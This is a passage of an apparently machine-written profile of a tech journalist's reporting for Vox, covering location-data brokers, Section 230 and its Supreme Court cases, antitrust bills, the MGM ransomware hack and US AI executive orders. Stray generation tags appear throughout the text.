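The FTC has since acted against several of these companies, including X-Mode and Mobilewalla, both of which Morrison named in 2020. In January 2025, it also finalized an order against Venntel, a broker that had sold location data to ICE and Customs and Border Protection. According to the letter from Senator Ron Wyden's office, the commission treats selling location data to the government without consumers' consent as an unfair business practice.

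Location SDKs are still common. In 2025 hackers broke into Gravy Analytics, Venntel's parent company, and exposed thousands of apps as possible sources of its data. Many of the developers said they knew nothing about the company. The following year EFF identified four advertising SDKs that collect location by default whenever an app has permission to use it. EFF also recorded what two Android apps sent out, the kind of test that Morrison's explainer lacked. Both apps sent precise coordinates to BidMachine, an advertising company that said in its documentation that it didn't collect them. BidMachine corrected the documentation after EFF asked about it, but didn't change the default.

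The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. At least 20 states have passed their own, and several of these address dark patterns, according to the law firm Koley Jessen's *What are Dark Patterns?*. Opting out of data sharing can still be hard. Gizmodo's *The dark patterns keeping you from opting out of data sharing are darker than ever, study finds* reported on a study by the privacy group EPIC, which found that more than a dozen platforms, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, didn't clearly link to their opt-out forms from their homepages or privacy policies. Meta replied that it doesn't sell users' information.

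The law on government purchases is also unsettled. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, when they compelled Google to hand over a man's location history. No court appears to have decided whether buying similar data counts as a search, and Congress has not enacted proposals to require a warrant, according to Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* (2026). An agency may therefore be able to buy data from a broker without a warrant, even if it would need one to demand the same data from a phone company.

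## Reporting on Big Tech regulation, cybersecurity and AI

Morrison also wrote about the law on online speech, ransomware attacks and President Biden's plan to regulate AI.

### Section 230

*Section 230, the internet law that's under threat, explained* (Morrison, 2023) describes where the law came from and why politicians in both parties wanted to change it. Vox published the article on May 28, 2020, the day President Trump signed an executive order against the law. It revised the article several times, most recently on February 23, 2023, just after the Supreme Court heard two cases that could have changed the law.

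In her example, a business defamed in a Yelp review can sue the reviewer but not Yelp. Section 230 also lets a site remove whatever it finds objectionable. Senator Ron Wyden, who wrote the provision with Chris Cox when both were in the House, calls these two protections a shield against lawsuits and a sword for moderating.

Wyden and Cox were reacting to two court decisions about early online services. In the first, a court found that CompuServe, which did not moderate what its users wrote, was not liable for a user's words. In the second, Stratton Oakmont, the brokerage in *The Wolf of Wall Street*, successfully sued Prodigy, which moderated its forums, after an anonymous user accused the firm's president of fraud. The court reasoned that a company with editorial control was as liable as the person who wrote the post.

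A service that tried to keep its forums clean therefore faced more legal risk than one that did nothing. Congress was considering the Communications Decency Act, which would have made sites responsible for indecent material their users posted. Wyden and Cox added an amendment, Section 230, that let sites moderate without being liable for what they missed. The act became law in 1996. The Supreme Court later struck down its indecency rules for restricting too much speech, but Section 230 survived. Morrison noted the irony that a law meant to restrict online speech ended up protecting it.

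Morrison wrote that without the law, the internet "as we know it today would not exist", and that if Congress repealed it, many sites built on users' posts would probably shut down. She argued that no company could check every post on a site with millions of users, or would want to risk a lawsuit over each one. A site that stopped moderating would soon fill with spam.

This is a good argument against going back to the law of the early 1990s, but lawmakers have other options. They could make a site liable only if it knows about an illegal post and fails to act. The European Union has a rule roughly like this, and Facebook and YouTube operate there. Under such a rule, though, a site that fears lawsuits may delete anything that draws a complaint. Morrison didn't discuss this alternative, and she offered no evidence beyond the argument itself for her prediction that sites would go offline.

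She also wrote that because Section 230 lets platforms choose what to host, people can't claim that a platform violated their constitutional right to free speech by banning them. This explanation is incomplete. The more basic reason is that the First Amendment restrains the government and not private companies, so these claims would fail even without Section 230.

Morrison presented the main complaints about Section 230 without taking a side. Some critics think it lets platforms ignore serious harm, while others think it lets them censor people for political reasons. She did correct Senator Ted Cruz, who had claimed in a 2018 article that the law required platforms to be "neutral public forums". It has no such requirement. Kosseff (2024), in *Have Trouble Understanding Section 230?*, made the same correction because the idea had come up again during arguments at the Supreme Court.

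Trump was the best-known person to lose his accounts. Twitter, Facebook and YouTube removed him after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Recode credits Morrison with an article about what he tried next. He could still publish on his own site, but the blog he launched that May closed in less than a month.

### The Supreme Court cases and the bills in Congress

Families of people killed in terrorist attacks brought both cases Morrison described. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of a woman killed in France in 2015 argued that YouTube had promoted Islamic State videos and sold advertising on them. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the family of a man killed in Turkey in 2017 argued that Twitter had broken a law against supporting terrorism by doing too little to find and remove Islamic State's posts.

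Morrison reported that several justices sounded doubtful about changing Section 230 in the Google case. In the Twitter case, they asked more about the terrorism law. As their questions suggested, the Court ruled for Twitter in May 2023 on the terrorism law alone, then sent the Google case back to a lower court without interpreting Section 230. Kosseff noted that the Google case had been the Court's first chance to interpret it.

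She also followed two state laws from 2021. Florida's prohibited certain platforms from banning politicians or media outlets, and Texas's prohibited large ones from removing posts because of their viewpoint. Courts had put both laws on hold when she last updated her article. The Supreme Court returned the two cases to lower courts in 2024 but said that the First Amendment protects platforms' decisions about what to host, as Freedom Forum's *What Is Section 230 and Why Should I Care?* explains. Platforms would therefore keep a constitutional right to moderate even if Congress repealed Section 230 and they lost their protection against lawsuits over users' posts.

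Congress had changed Section 230 in 2018 to make platforms potentially liable for prostitution ads that other people posted. Supporters said this would help the authorities pursue sites used for sex trafficking. Morrison warned that one exception could lead to more. The EARN IT Act, from the Republican Lindsey Graham and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, had got further than any other proposal since then. It would remove Section 230's protection from platforms that didn't follow a set of practices for detecting and removing child sexual abuse material. A Senate committee approved it, but the full Senate never voted on it, and the sponsors were planning a third attempt.

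Biden also wanted to change the law. He had called for its repeal as a candidate, then asked Congress to reform it as president. Morrison expected little to happen until Congress agreed on what was wrong with the law. Her forecast was reasonable because many Republicans wanted platforms to remove less content, while many Democrats wanted them to remove more.

### Antitrust

Morrison's antitrust work at Vox is much harder to document, although antitrust was her official beat from October 2021. In the months before that, her colleagues covered the subject. Jason Del Rey reported on Biden's antitrust appointments and wrote about one appointee, the legal scholar Lina Khan. Shirin Ghaffary explained the bills that House Democrats introduced in June 2021. Morrison appeared on Recode's podcast that month to discuss other topics, such as Amazon Sidewalk, a feature that shared Echo speaker owners'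 internet connections with their neighbors.

One of the House bills became the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. It would stop the largest platforms from favoring their own products over those of businesses that depend on the platforms. Amazon, for example, could not give its own goods an unfair advantage over other sellers' goods on its site. The House bill covered only companies with at least 50 million monthly US users and a market value of at least $600 billion. It allowed fines of up to 15 percent of a company's US revenue.

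Senators Amy Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley, who sponsored the American Innovation and Choice Online Act in the Senate, said that big technology companies were abusing their power and harming competitors and consumers. The industry lobbied hard against the bill. The senators introduced it shortly before Morrison's promotion, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 16–6 in January 2022. Neither the full Senate nor the House voted on its version. Klobuchar tried again in June 2023, but that bill did not get out of committee.

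The Justice Department's case against Google over online search went to trial in September 2023, about two months before Vox laid Morrison off. The department argued that Google had illegally protected a monopoly, partly by paying companies like Apple to make it the default search engine. Google answered that people used its search engine because it was the best, and that they could easily switch to another.

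A federal judge ruled against Google in August 2024, but in September 2025 he declined to break up the company or make it sell its Chrome browser. One reason was that AI already threatened Google's search business, according to Bloomberg's *How An AI Threat Saved Google In Its Antitrust Case* (2025). The bill and the trial both fell within Morrison's beat, but that doesn't prove she wrote any particular Vox article about them.

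### Ransomware and the MGM hack

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organization's files until the organization pays the attackers, who often steal the data as well. Morrison wrote about it in June 2021, after attacks on the Colonial pipeline and the world's largest meat producer. Hackers had also breached New York City's transit agency that April. On Recode's podcast, she discussed why such attacks seemed to be getting more common and what companies could do about them.

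Morrison covered the cyberattack on MGM Resorts in *The chaotic and cinematic MGM casino hack, explained*, which Vox published on September 15, 2023. The company, which owns hotels and casinos in Las Vegas and elsewhere, had announced four days earlier that a security problem was affecting its systems. Slot machines and digital room keys stopped working, the company's website went down, and guests had trouble booking rooms. MGM later put the cost at about $100 million.

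People linked the attack to two groups, Scattered Spider and ALPHV (also known as BlackCat). Both could have played a part, since ALPHV supplied ransomware to other criminals and Scattered Spider was one of its affiliates.

Morrison reported the hackers' claim that they had got in by deceiving staff over the phone, but she attributed it to them and said it was unconfirmed. Such caution is justified because extortionists profit from seeming capable. A frightened victim is more likely to pay, and a group can gain a reputation by taking credit for someone else's attack.

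Other accounts were more definite than Morrison's. *Over the past few weeks, MGM and Caesars were both hacked* (Turton, Palmeri and Manson, 2023), published two days before her article, reported that the same group had breached both casino companies. *Data Breach and Cyber Attacks on Las Vegas’ Biggest Casinos* (MacMillan, 2023), a student paper that cites Morrison's article, repeated the hackers' story about MGM as fact.

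### AI in insurance and Biden's executive order

Morrison also wrote about AI, though it was outside her original assignment. In 2021 she covered Lemonade, an insurance company that uses chatbots and AI to process claims. Many people objected when the company boasted on Twitter about how its AI reviewed claims. Morrison explained the controversy on a Recode podcast episode called "Why you should be wary of AI and your insurance claim", but the title may not be her wording.

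Morrison's main article on AI policy is *President Biden's new plan to regulate AI*, which Vox published on October 31, 2023. The day before, Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, the most comprehensive step the US government had taken on AI.

Morrison covered the order's requirement that developers of the largest AI models report to the government and share safety test results. The reporting rule applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. She also covered the order's response to biological and nuclear risks, including the possibility that AI could help people make biological or nuclear weapons.

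The order also addressed more familiar problems. According to Lawfare, a site about law and national security, the order aimed to ensure that personal data was handled lawfully and securely and to protect people from fraud and discrimination. Biden also told agencies to develop ways of labeling AI-generated content and required many of them to appoint a chief AI officer. He didn't ban high-risk uses of AI, require companies to get a license for advanced models, or make developers disclose what data they had trained their models on. The lack of a disclosure rule mattered for privacy because people could not use the order to find out whether a company had trained a model on their data.

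Morrison thought the order could achieve only a limited amount without Congress. She quoted Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who led the House AI Caucus. He praised the order as a "comprehensive strategy for responsible innovation" but said Congress still had to pass legislation. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was already pushing for it. Beyer belonged to the president's party and would have had a vote on any such law, so his praise and his call for legislation are less surprising than an opponent's criticism would have been. But he and Morrison were right that the order was limited, because a president can direct agencies to use only the powers they already have. Only Congress can give them new ones, and the next president can cancel the instructions.

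Opponents thought the order already went too far. Cruz, responding to a draft, said it created "barriers to innovation disguised as safety measures". The US Chamber of Commerce and technology industry groups also criticized it.

Morrison's reporting on the order's safety rules doesn't show whether she shared the fears behind them. No known article by her gives her view on AI alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend) or on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

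Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Three days later he signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". As *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the new order required agencies to revise or rescind policies based on Biden's and to produce an AI action plan within 180 days. The plan, released that July, aims to speed up innovation, build infrastructure such as data centers and strengthen the US position in international AI diplomacy and security, but it places no binding obligations on developers. Agencies that regulate fields such as medicine and consumer finance still issue their own guidance on AI.

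In December 2025, Trump signed another order, telling federal agencies to develop a unified national policy and challenge conflicting state AI laws in court. He also made some federal funding depend on whether states complied, with an exemption for child safety laws.
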